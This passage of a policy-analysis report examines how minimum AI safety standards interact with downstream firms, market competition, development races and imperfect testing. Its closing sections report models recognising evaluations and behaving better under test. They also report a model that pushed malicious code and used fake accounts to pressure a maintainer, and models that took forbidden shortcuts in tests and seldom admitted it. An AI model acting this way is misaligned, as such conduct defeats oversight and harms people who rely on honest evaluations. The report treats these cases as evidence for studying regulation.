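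When safety and performance interfere strongly with each other, the developer and the downstream firm specialise. If only one of them has a floor, that firm does the safety work and the other works on performance. Specialising avoids the extra cost of doing both kinds of work in one firm.

### A model without backfiring

Tsoy considers one developer that sells access to its model to several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each downstream firm. The downstream firms do further safety training and then compete for customers. Accidents cost the downstream firms money, and more safety data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns.

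Suppose a downstream firm's accidents cost it 100/T, where T is the total amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, and each unit the firm collects costs 1. Its total cost is lowest at T = 10. The firm therefore adds 6 units if the developer's training is worth 4 units to it, and 8 if that training is worth only 2. T is 10 in both cases, and would be higher only if the developer alone supplied more than 10.

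A floor of 9 changes nothing, because the downstream firm was going to reach 10 whatever the developer did. The rule gives the developer no new assurance. A floor of 12 makes the downstream firm add 8 units instead of 6. Tsoy proves that a binding floor on the finished product never reduces the developer's safety work, and may increase it if the developer was already doing all the work.

A floor on the developer has a weak effect in this model. If the regulator makes the developer raise its safety contribution from 4 to 7, each downstream firm cuts its own from 6 to 3, and the chatbot's total safety stays at 10. The chatbot becomes safer only when the developer's contribution exceeds 10.

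Such a floor can still save money, because the developer's work serves every downstream firm. Suppose there are 16 of them, the developer's data costs as much per unit as theirs, and its usefulness to each firm grows with the square root of its amount. If the developer captures half of the savings it creates for its customers, it builds up a stock of 16 units, including one that the model starts with. This stock saves each firm 4 units of its own data. The developer then pays for 15 units and each firm for 6, which makes 111 in total. If a floor raised the developer's stock to 64 units, it would save each firm 8. The developer would pay for 63 units and each firm for only 2, which makes 95 in total, and every chatbot would be as safe as before.

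Both models contain a cooperation problem that a floor on the developer can help solve. In Tsoy's model, the developer does too little because its customers keep part of the benefit.

His model is less informative about performance because it assumes that the downstream firms have already settled on the best balance between safety and usefulness, and that more safety data only brings the chatbot closer to that balance. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

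### Where the two models part

Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and leave out downstream competition and bargaining over fees. The costs matter because they determine how a downstream firm responds to a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' game, where the floor backfires, the downstream firm adds a fixed amount of safety, so any cut by the developer lowers the total unless a floor forces the downstream firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's game, the downstream firm adds enough safety to reach a fixed total even without a floor.

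Both responses follow from the value and cost of safety. The firm adds a fixed amount when each unit of safety is worth the same but each further unit of its own work costs more. It tops up to a fixed total when each unit costs the same but each further unit is worth less. Tsoy shows in an appendix that the firm still tops up under many other forms of accident cost, but he keeps the cost of each unit of data constant, and topping up to a fixed total depends on that.

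Real firms probably face both rising marginal costs and falling marginal value. Let k be how fast the downstream firm's marginal cost rises, and v how fast the value of another unit of safety falls. When the developer cuts its safety work by one unit, the finished product loses k/(k + v) units of safety. This fraction is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

In a case halfway between, costs are the same as in the first example, but each firm earns β − β² from a product with safety β. If the developer cuts its work by 0.1, the downstream firm makes up half of the cut, and the product's safety falls by 0.05. The unregulated product has a safety of 0.3, and floors between about 0.276 and 0.3 backfire. They reduce safety by at most 8%, compared with 25% in the first example. A floor can therefore backfire even when the downstream firm makes up part of the developer's cut, but the loss is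 smaller.

How the fee is set also matters. A developer paid a fixed share of revenue gets the same share whoever does the safety work. But if the two firms negotiate the fee after the developer has finished, leaving more of that work to the customer makes the developer's model less valuable.

In the example with fixed-amount costs, suppose instead that the downstream firm collects all the revenue and then splits its surplus equally with the developer through a fee. Without a floor, the product's safety reaches 0.75 and the developer again earns 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.74. If the developer stops its safety work, the downstream firm has to spend 0.548 to reach the floor, which leaves a surplus of 0.192. The developer's share is 0.096, so stopping would nearly halve its profit. A floor below the level the product would reach anyway can only shrink the surplus the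 firms share, so a developer paid out of that surplus has no reason to exploit the rule by cutting its own safety work.

A floor can therefore backfire only if the downstream firm would leave at least part of the gap unfilled without a rule, and the developer's pay doesn't fall much when the rule makes that firm fill it. Neither condition holds in Tsoy's model, which is why the floor doesn't backfire there. Competition between downstream firms affects how much safety they want, but it isn't the reason.

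The models also have conflicting implications for a regulator. In the first, a floor on the developer alone reliably makes the product safer, while a low floor on the product is risky. In the second, a floor on the product is harmless or helpful, while a moderate floor on the developer only moves work from one firm to another. In either model, floors on both firms raise safety as long as the product's floor is above the safety level it would have without regulation and neither firm withdraws. But the regulator then has to know roughly how safe the unregulated product would be.

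### What evidence would decide between them

Laufer and colleagues note that there are few observable cases of AI safety regulation, and they look for parallels elsewhere. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe, which didn't moderate, escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230, which shields internet services from such liability, partly because it worried that companies would stop moderating. The example shows that a badly designed rule can discourage safety work, in this case by penalising the work itself. A safety floor that backfires does so differently, by letting one firm leave the work to another.

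Their example of Amazon is closer. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors, which were under pressure from its strict policies, and Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible. A large company may well do less for safety when the legal duties fall on its smaller partners. But the case doesn't show that the duties backfired, which would mean that deliveries were more dangerous than if the contractors had had no duties either.

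For AI, the most useful evidence would come from how downstream firms react when the model they build on changes. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version is sometimes less safe in a particular respect. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was less safe in one respect than Claude Opus 5 when tested on the bare programming interface. Researchers could test the products of firms that switched from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, and ask the firms whether they changed their filters, testing and human review. If the finished products became less safe by the same amount as the model, the firms were adding a fixed amount of safety. If the products stayed as safe as before because the firms did more, they were topping up. The comparison should cover firms that had no floor to meet, since a binding floor would make both kinds of firm fill the gap.

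A firm that adapts a model might top up its safety to a required level or add a fixed amount. A clinical software company whose hospital customers insist on a maximum error rate will probably keep working until it meets that rate. A small company that runs the same standard filter and checklist on every model adds a fixed amount. To top up after the model changes, a firm also has to notice the change. Fast Company Middle East notes that a downstream firm can't easily identify the vulnerabilities it inherits. A firm won't voluntarily fill a gap it doesn't know about.

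Both models assume that one firm's safety work can replace the other's, which may be wrong for some flaws. If only the developer can fix a vulnerability, a downstream firm can't meet a floor that tests for it unless the developer fixes it. The developer would lose the sale if it cut this work, so the floor would give it a reason to continue. A floor is more likely to backfire when the downstream firm can block the harm at some expense, such as by paying a human reviewer to catch bad medical advice.

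Researchers would also need to know how developers are paid. A posted price per token is closer to revenue sharing, because the developer earns more when the finished product sells well, regardless of which firm made it safe. A large customer can negotiate its own price and demand a discount for a model that needs more work. The risk that a floor backfires may therefore be greater where many small firms buy at list prices than where a few large ones negotiate.

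A safety rule for a single industry would allow a more direct test. If downstream firms add fixed amounts of safety and developers earn a share of revenue, a rule for medical products should lead developers to do less general safety work, which should make legal and financial products built on the same models less safe. If downstream firms top up, those products should stay as safe as before. To separate the rule's effect from general improvements in AI models, researchers could compare these legal and financial products with products built on models that few medical firms use.

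## How competition between developers changes the effect of a floor

Developers can compete for customers, and they can also race to be the first to build a much more capable model. Competition for customers can lead the safest firm to exceed a floor it would otherwise have ignored. In a race, the effect of a floor depends on whether the required safety work slows the firms.

### Rivalry for customers

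Suppose one maker sells a cheap ladder that holds 120 kg, and another sells an expensive one that holds 180 kg. Each can charge a good price because the ladders suit different customers. If a law then requires ladders to hold at least 150 kg, the cheap ladder becomes a closer substitute for the expensive one, and both makers have to cut their prices. The maker of the stronger ladder can restore some of the difference between the two ladders by making its own hold 190 kg, even though it already met the new standard.

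Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that compete on price when better quality raises the cost of developing a product but not the cost of each unit sold. The paper showed that when a floor forces the worse firm to improve, the better firm raises its quality too, but never enough to restore the whole difference between them. Prices therefore fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every customer is better off. By contrast, the single developer earlier in the report ignored any floor below its preferred safety level.

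Whether a floor raises total welfare depends on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) models firms that choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. In this model, a mild floor reduces total welfare. Firms compete less fiercely on quantity than on price, so their products start out closer in quality and a floor does less to lower prices.

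*A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) gives explicit formulas for quantity competition. The table applies the paper's assumptions about customers and costs to both types of competition, with a floor that raises the weaker product's quality by about a third. Each pair of figures shows the result in arbitrary units, first without the floor and then with it.

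| | Firms compete on price | Firms compete on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker product's quality | 24.1, 32.0 | 45.1, 60.0 |
| Better product's quality | 126.7, 128.0 | 126.0, 126.7 |
| Share of people who buy | 78.7%, 80.0% | 72.5%, 71.6% |
| Customers' total gain | 21.6, 23.9 | 20.1, 21.6 |
| Both firms' total profit | 13.0, 11.6 | 11.1, 8.9 |
| Change in gain plus profit | +2.6% | −2.0% |

The better firm raises its quality in both cases, but only by about 1% or less. Welfare changes in opposite directions. It falls under quantity competition, where the firms lose more than the customers gain and some people stop buying. These totals leave out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Ronnen points out that such effects strengthen the case for a floor on safety products, and they could also outweigh the 2% welfare loss in the right-hand column.

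Crampes and Hollander (1995) studied price competition when a better product also costs more per unit to make. A floor then works well if it brings the two firms' products closer together in quality. This requires the better firm's unit costs to rise sufficiently faster than the weaker firm's as each improves its product. Otherwise, the better firm may improve its product so much that the quality gap grows. According to Napel and Oldehaver, Crampes and Hollander found that total welfare can then fall. Ecchia and Lambertini (1995), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion*, instead report the finding as welfare always rising, though sometimes only the weaker firm's customers benefit.

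In Ecchia and Lambertini's example, which has rising unit costs, the better firm reacts more strongly than in the table, adding one unit of quality for every three that the floor adds to the weaker product. But the floor that is best for society reduces the better firm's market share from 50% to 36% and its profit by 64%, while the weaker firm's profit rises by 18%. A developer known for safety may therefore have a commercial reason to oppose a floor that mainly affects its rivals.

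A leading developer may also be able to influence the floor. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell find that if the firm with the higher-quality product commits to its quality before the regulator acts, it can induce the regulator to set a weaker standard.

Arora and Gangopadhyay (1995) use a similar model to explain why firms voluntarily exceed environmental standards. Some customers will pay more for a cleaner product, so one firm exceeds the standard to attract them while its rival serves everyone else. If both firms were at the floor, they could compete only on price.

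### Which of these assumptions fit AI developers

Ronnen's assumption about costs fits AI developers fairly well. A developer pays for safety training once, however many people use the model, and the latest classifiers add little to the computing needed for each request.

His assumption about prices is more doubtful. Developers post prices, but they also run short of computing capacity, as Anthropic did when it limited subscribers' use of Claude Fable 5. When firms must choose their capacity well before they set prices, the result can resemble competition on quantity. A floor would then do less to raise the safety of the best model.

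The effect of a floor also depends on the number of developers. Pezzino finds that a floor raises average quality when three firms compete on quantity, and contrasts this with earlier findings for price competition among more than two firms. Ronnen's result for two firms may therefore not hold in a market with five or six large developers.

The biggest obstacle to competing on safety is that customers have to notice it and be willing to pay for it. A company that uses a coding agent will soon find out if the agent deletes files by mistake, so developers can compete on preventing that. Safeguards against misuse by strangers don't help a product stand out to buyers, so competing on safety gives developers no reason to exceed the minimum standard for these safeguards.

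When customers do notice safety, a floor on it may also affect performance. If the law makes all coding agents equally careful, developers can no longer attract customers by being more careful than a rival, so they may try to make their agents faster or more skilled instead. The models above can't show this effect because they represent quality as a single number.

### A race to be first

In the models above, the second-best firm still has customers, whereas in a race most of the value goes to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses such a race, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates that paper's formulas.

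Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't mind at all, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

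Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7, the runner-up has 0.4, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3 compared with 0.24 for losing. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up would have to choose just under 0.2 to win, and its payoff would be about 0.2 whether it won or lost. The leader therefore chooses 0.5, the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 50%, even though the leader would prefer to be completely safe.

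More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's advantage over the next team tends to be smaller. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team average to 42%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can be higher when teams know one another's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that such knowledge can also reduce risk, because teams compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart.

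Suppose a floor in this model stops any team from setting its safety below 0.4. The runner-up's best possible score is then 0, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 30%. The leader was already above 0.4, but it couldn't go higher without risking a loss while the runner-up was free to cut its own safety. The leader now exceeds the floor by its lead, 0.3, while two evenly matched teams would both stop at the floor. The winner's score also falls from 0.2 to 0, so the AI arrives later.

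The floor works only if it applies to both teams. If only the leader has to meet a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to about 60%. A national floor that doesn't cover foreign competitors, or one that exempts a fast-growing entrant, could raise the risk in the same way.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round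 had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of losing everything, but only for players who won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which a player chose Unsafe. Players who chose it in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on their group.

Under these rules, a player could gain a lot by choosing Unsafe just once. If both players chose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, each would receive 59 points. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win the whole prize and expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group.

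The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60% group. Participants' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played either.

The clearest of the other patterns in the choices of 338 participants was that players reacted to their rival. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

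The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not lower the odds. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

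In the experiment, which didn't include a floor, a higher private penalty had little detectable effect, but unsafe play was more common when a rival chose Unsafe. If that link is causal, a rule that stops both players from choosing Unsafe may work better than a higher penalty, because neither would have an unsafe rival to respond to. But companies have lawyers, boards and years to plan, so they may respond more to a penalty than people did in a short online game.

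### When cheaper safety leads firms to take more risk

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may drive faster. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which AI developers do the same. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, argues that competition makes the problem worse because developers take extra risk to beat their rivals.

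Suppose two developers each offer a model with performance 8 and a 10% chance of disaster. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. If both developers stayed at 8, the risk would be 5%. But if a model at performance 9 now carries a 10% risk, each developer may move to 9 to avoid losing to the other, which would leave the models more capable but as dangerous as before.

Modeling Cooperation notes that developers already at a performance boundary, where further improvement is prohibitively expensive, can't turn a safety breakthrough into more performance, so the breakthrough makes their models safer. Reckless developers are more likely to be at this boundary, so a small breakthrough may improve safety more among them than among fairly careful developers. Total risk can rise after a breakthrough, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks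 are unlikely to hold in practice.

An outcome standard limits risk compensation. If the law in the example allowed at most a 5% chance of disaster, developers would have to use the whole breakthrough for safety. A process standard only requires certain safety work, so developers can do that work and then offset it by building a riskier model.

The price of computing power can also change the balance between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. When each improves with the square root of the computing power used for it, a higher price makes identical developers safer only if each 1% rise in performance reduces safety by more than 1%. In that case, expensive computing power holds back performance, which would otherwise grow faster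 than the developers could make it safe.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can barely compete and the subsidised developer has less need to cut corners on safety. A small subsidy may make the outcome less safe. This suggests that a floor's effect on competition could matter as much as the safety work it requires. If meeting the floor is so expensive that only one strong developer remains, that developer faces less pressure to hurry. If the floor mainly burdens the leader, it brings the competitors closer together.

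### Why requiring more safety work may not slow a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what a floor on safety effort would do in a scenario where three AI companies go through a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among making its models more capable, researching safety and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

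The next table compares a floor on the share of computing power used for safety with a common rule that caps the share used for capability research. The durations for the two floors follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Rule for all three companies | Share for safety | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
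| Safety floor of 10% | 10% | 59% | 17 months | 67.5% |
| Safety floor of 25% | 25% | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Best research limit that adds at most 12 months | 5% | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best research limit with no maximum delay | 5% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fivefold increase in safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. The best research limit reduces it by 69 points without increasing the share for safety. Combining that kind of limit with a 25% share for safety lowers the risk to 4.1%.

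The safety floor makes the race slightly faster. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole takeoff. Under the common rule, companies accept another month of delay if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025, enough to offset waiting a month longer for their profits. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. About 0.075 of this comes from the better odds of winning the prize by moving faster, and another 0.005 comes from each company bearing only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

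None of these amounts depends on how much safety research a company does. A floor on safety effort makes speed less dangerous but leaves the reward for finishing early unchanged, so the companies speed up, which is another case of risk compensation. Judging by Gan's figures for more productive safety research, a safety floor of 25% would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to roughly 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%. Speeding up therefore cancels about a quarter of that improvement.

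In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, by contrast, a floor slows the winner because precautions directly reduce its speed. Gan's companies can increase both safety research and capability research by taking computing power from customers. If they use 25% of their computing power for safety research and 75% for capability research, none is left for customers. The companies accept this because the model leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff. Real developers need that income to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less than Gan's do. If they couldn't reduce their service to customers at all, the computing power for extra safety research would have to come from capability research, and the floor would slow the race.

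A floor on outcomes could also slow companies down. If a regulator could measure and cap each company's risk, a company that sped up would have to become safer in some other way or slow down again. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe under such a regime at 40%. Gan uses this judgement as an input, so his model provides no independent support for it. He applies his result to the White House Accord of September 2026, whose safety audits leave companies free to choose their speed.

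### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff also come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strongly the prize must depend on speed for them to choose that share. The model therefore doesn't predict the 18 months. It does produce the 69 months, but that figure depends on those inputs and on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk.

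Gan's result depends on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower company reaches each level of capability with more of it. If companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only expose them to danger for longer, and neither racing companies nor companies under a common rule would slow down. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, and that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the companies do. Over 69 months, computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold, so progress continues even when only 0.06% of it goes to capability research.

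Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe in an unrestricted race. The common rule still lowers the risk a lot, to 3.8%, but the gap is 21 percentage points instead of the 69 in the main case. The prize accounts for 44% of the gap, down from 65%, when averaged over the two orders in which the causes of hurry can be removed. The rest comes from each company ignoring the risk it imposes on the others.

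The model can't reproduce the assumed race if takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The comparison between a safety floor and a limit on speed is therefore more useful than any single percentage in the table.

Gan also finds that two racing companies would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, which is about the same risk as three companies with a 25% safety floor. Four companies would take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. If only one of the three companies adopted the common rule's research share, the others would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall to 57%.

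If each company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, so all would voluntarily slow to the common rule's pace. Gan acknowledges that in practice, publication is delayed and would also help foreign rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect to lose on average from success. Each firm would gain if everyone stopped, but has a reason to continue while its rivals do.

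### When competitors slow down without a rule

Firms that share the risk of disaster have some reason to be careful even without regulation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. They face a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm's technology goes beyond what current safety methods can handle. If the hazard is low, both race. If it is high, they can hold development to the pace of safety methods, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both outcomes are equilibria, so each firm does best to race if the other races and to hold back if the other holds back.

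A floor could be especially useful in the middle range. If a rule barred both firms from outpacing current safety methods, each could expect the other to hold back, and neither would gain by breaking the rule alone. The rule would then be easier to enforce than in a race where each firm always wants to cheat.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a higher hazard and faster progress in safety both favour restraint. A floor that only made accidents less likely could therefore move firms from restraint to racing. A floor that led firms to develop better safety methods more quickly would instead encourage restraint.

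Firms' restraint also depends on how well they can observe each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology, with the risk disappearing once all have stopped. If firms can observe each other perfectly, they push the technology only up to a ceiling. If they learn only later that a rival has stopped, they may go past that ceiling, because each continues in the hope that the other will stop first. A rule requiring developers to promptly disclose that they had paused or resumed training could reduce this danger, even if it required no additional safety work.

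Competition can lead firms to release models too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy too early, especially when their systems rely on similar technology. But a firm may also wait too long so that it can learn from a rival's experience. A floor that keeps unsafe models off the market would help prevent premature releases, but it would not make a waiting firm release sooner.

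## When passing the test differs from being safe

The formal models assume that a regulator can see an AI system's true safety, β, but a real regulator sees a test score. That score can be wrong by chance. It can also be systematically wrong, because developers concentrate on what the test covers and some systems behave differently when they detect a test.

### Random error and safety margins

Suppose a model must score at least 0.95 on a test with a standard error of 0.01, which means that scores typically miss the model's true level by about 0.01. A model whose true level is exactly 0.95 fails about half the time. A firm that wants to pass 99% of the time needs a model whose true level is about 0.973, which is 2.33 standard errors above the required score.

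A firm with a safety level of 0.973 may place no value on safety above the required 0.95 and keep the margin only to avoid failing the test by chance. A more precise test would show whether this is the case. If the regulator uses four times as many questions, the standard error halves, and a firm that only wants to pass can drop to about 0.962. A firm that prefers 0.973 because its customers pay for it will stay there.

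The Chinese standard described earlier draws 300 dangerous questions and allows 15 failures. To pass this part 99% of the time, a model needs a true refusal rate of about 97.2% on such questions, not 95%. To pass the harmless part as reliably, it can have a true refusal rate of only about 2.8% there, not 5%. A model with true rates of exactly 95% and 5% would pass both parts only about a third of the time. Random error therefore tightens both limits, and a developer already on its performance frontier can't improve both rates without better methods. With ten times as many questions in each part, true rates of 95.8% and 4.2% would be enough.

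These margins assume that a firm loses a lot by failing the test. If it can quietly retake the test, it may aim below the floor. With a standard error of 0.01, a model with a true score of 0.94 has a 16% chance of passing once but a 58% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The regulator can prevent this by counting every attempt. A firm could also try several auditors and choose the most lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop that.

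### Effort moves to what the test measures

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. A teacher, for example, prepares pupils for exams and also encourages their curiosity. A bonus for exam results raises the teacher's reward for exam practice but not for encouraging curiosity. If both take time from the same working day, the teacher spends less time on curiosity. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, even if exams perfectly measure what they cover.

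A floor on refusal rates can have the same effect. Let m be the safety the test measures, such as refusing single dangerous requests, and u the safety it doesn't, such as behaving well in long conversations. Suppose the developer earns 0.6 for each unit of either and pays m² + u² + mu. The mu term is an added cost that arises because both kinds of work need the same researchers. Without a floor, the developer chooses 0.2 of each. A floor of 0.4 on m raises m from 0.2 to 0.4 and leads the developer to cut u from 0.2 to 0.1.

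Total safety still rises, from 0.4 to 0.5. But if a unit of u prevents three times as much harm as a unit of m, the total benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.7. In this example, the floor does more harm than good whenever a unit of u prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of m. If the two kinds of work help each other instead, the floor raises both.

Refusal rates are also fairly easy to raise without making a model much safer. Under the Chinese standard, the company compiles the question bank itself, so it can choose questions that its model easily recognises as dangerous. It can also stay within the limit on mistaken refusals by having the model give vague, useless answers to harmless questions, since these don't count as refusals. A company could therefore pass both parts with a model that is neither very safe nor very useful.

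A regulator can reduce these problems by testing more kinds of harm and keeping the questions secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and pass criteria instead of just validating the company's choices. The developer then has to prepare for a wider range of tests, so its preparation becomes more like general safety work.

### A car that recognised its test

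Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a laboratory test. It detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators made the deception public in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

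Running the emissions controls fully all the time would have made Volkswagen's cars less attractive to drivers, for example by increasing fuel use or requiring more frequent servicing. Volkswagen avoided this trade-off with software that made the same car clean in the laboratory and more convenient, but dirtier, on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have missed them, however precise the tests were. The European Union later added road driving to its approval tests.

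An AI developer could submit a more cautious model for testing than the one it sells. A regulator can guard against this by testing the public product unannounced. But an AI model may also behave differently in a test even if no one designed it to.

### When a model recognises the test

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which tested four Claude models in simulated jobs as researchers at an AI company. None of them spontaneously sabotaged the research in any of the 297 scenarios. However, when asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use, so the institute couldn't rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised a test. More realistic scenarios help somewhat. A tool that UK AISI built in 2025 made models much less likely to consider that they were being tested,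 but a model that doesn't raise the possibility may still be able to recognise a test.

A model can learn to recognize safety tests without being taught to. OpenAI found that the share of safety-test samples in which its o3 model stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training for capability alone. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that leading Chinese models had gone from near zero to close to the American level within a few months.

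Whether a model recognises a test matters for a minimum safety standard only if this changes its behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A minimum standard based on such a test could keep a model off the market even if it would be safe enough in real use.

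In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If a regulator required models to avoid the shortcut in 90% of attempts, Fable 5.2 would pass with the line, at 93%, and fail without it, at 66%.

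These results are more consistent than they seem, because the added line also told Fable 5.2 what the test was for. But peralice's experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 don't establish the size of the effect either. Its researchers examined the model's internal state in simulated situations and judged that in 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A regulator could correct for a known gap between test and use by raising the required score, but not if the gap's size and direction are both unknown, or if the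 gap differs between developers.

A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

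Newer models behaved better in this situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized the test. Under a minimum safety standard based on the test, both would count as the same improvement.

Models can also pass a test by breaking its rules. All five leading models in another set of AISI's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, and when questioned later, they admitted wrongdoing in fewer than half of cases, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An evaluator who reads only the final score would miss this, so someone has to check how the model got that score.

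### What tests, process rules and audits can verify

Outside reviewers can look at things that a test score leaves out, but how much they can verify depends on what the company lets them see.

| Method | What it can verify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | How one version of the model behaved on the chosen tasks | Other harms, and different behaviour in real use |
| Process requirement | Whether the firm took the required steps | Whether the steps made the model safer |
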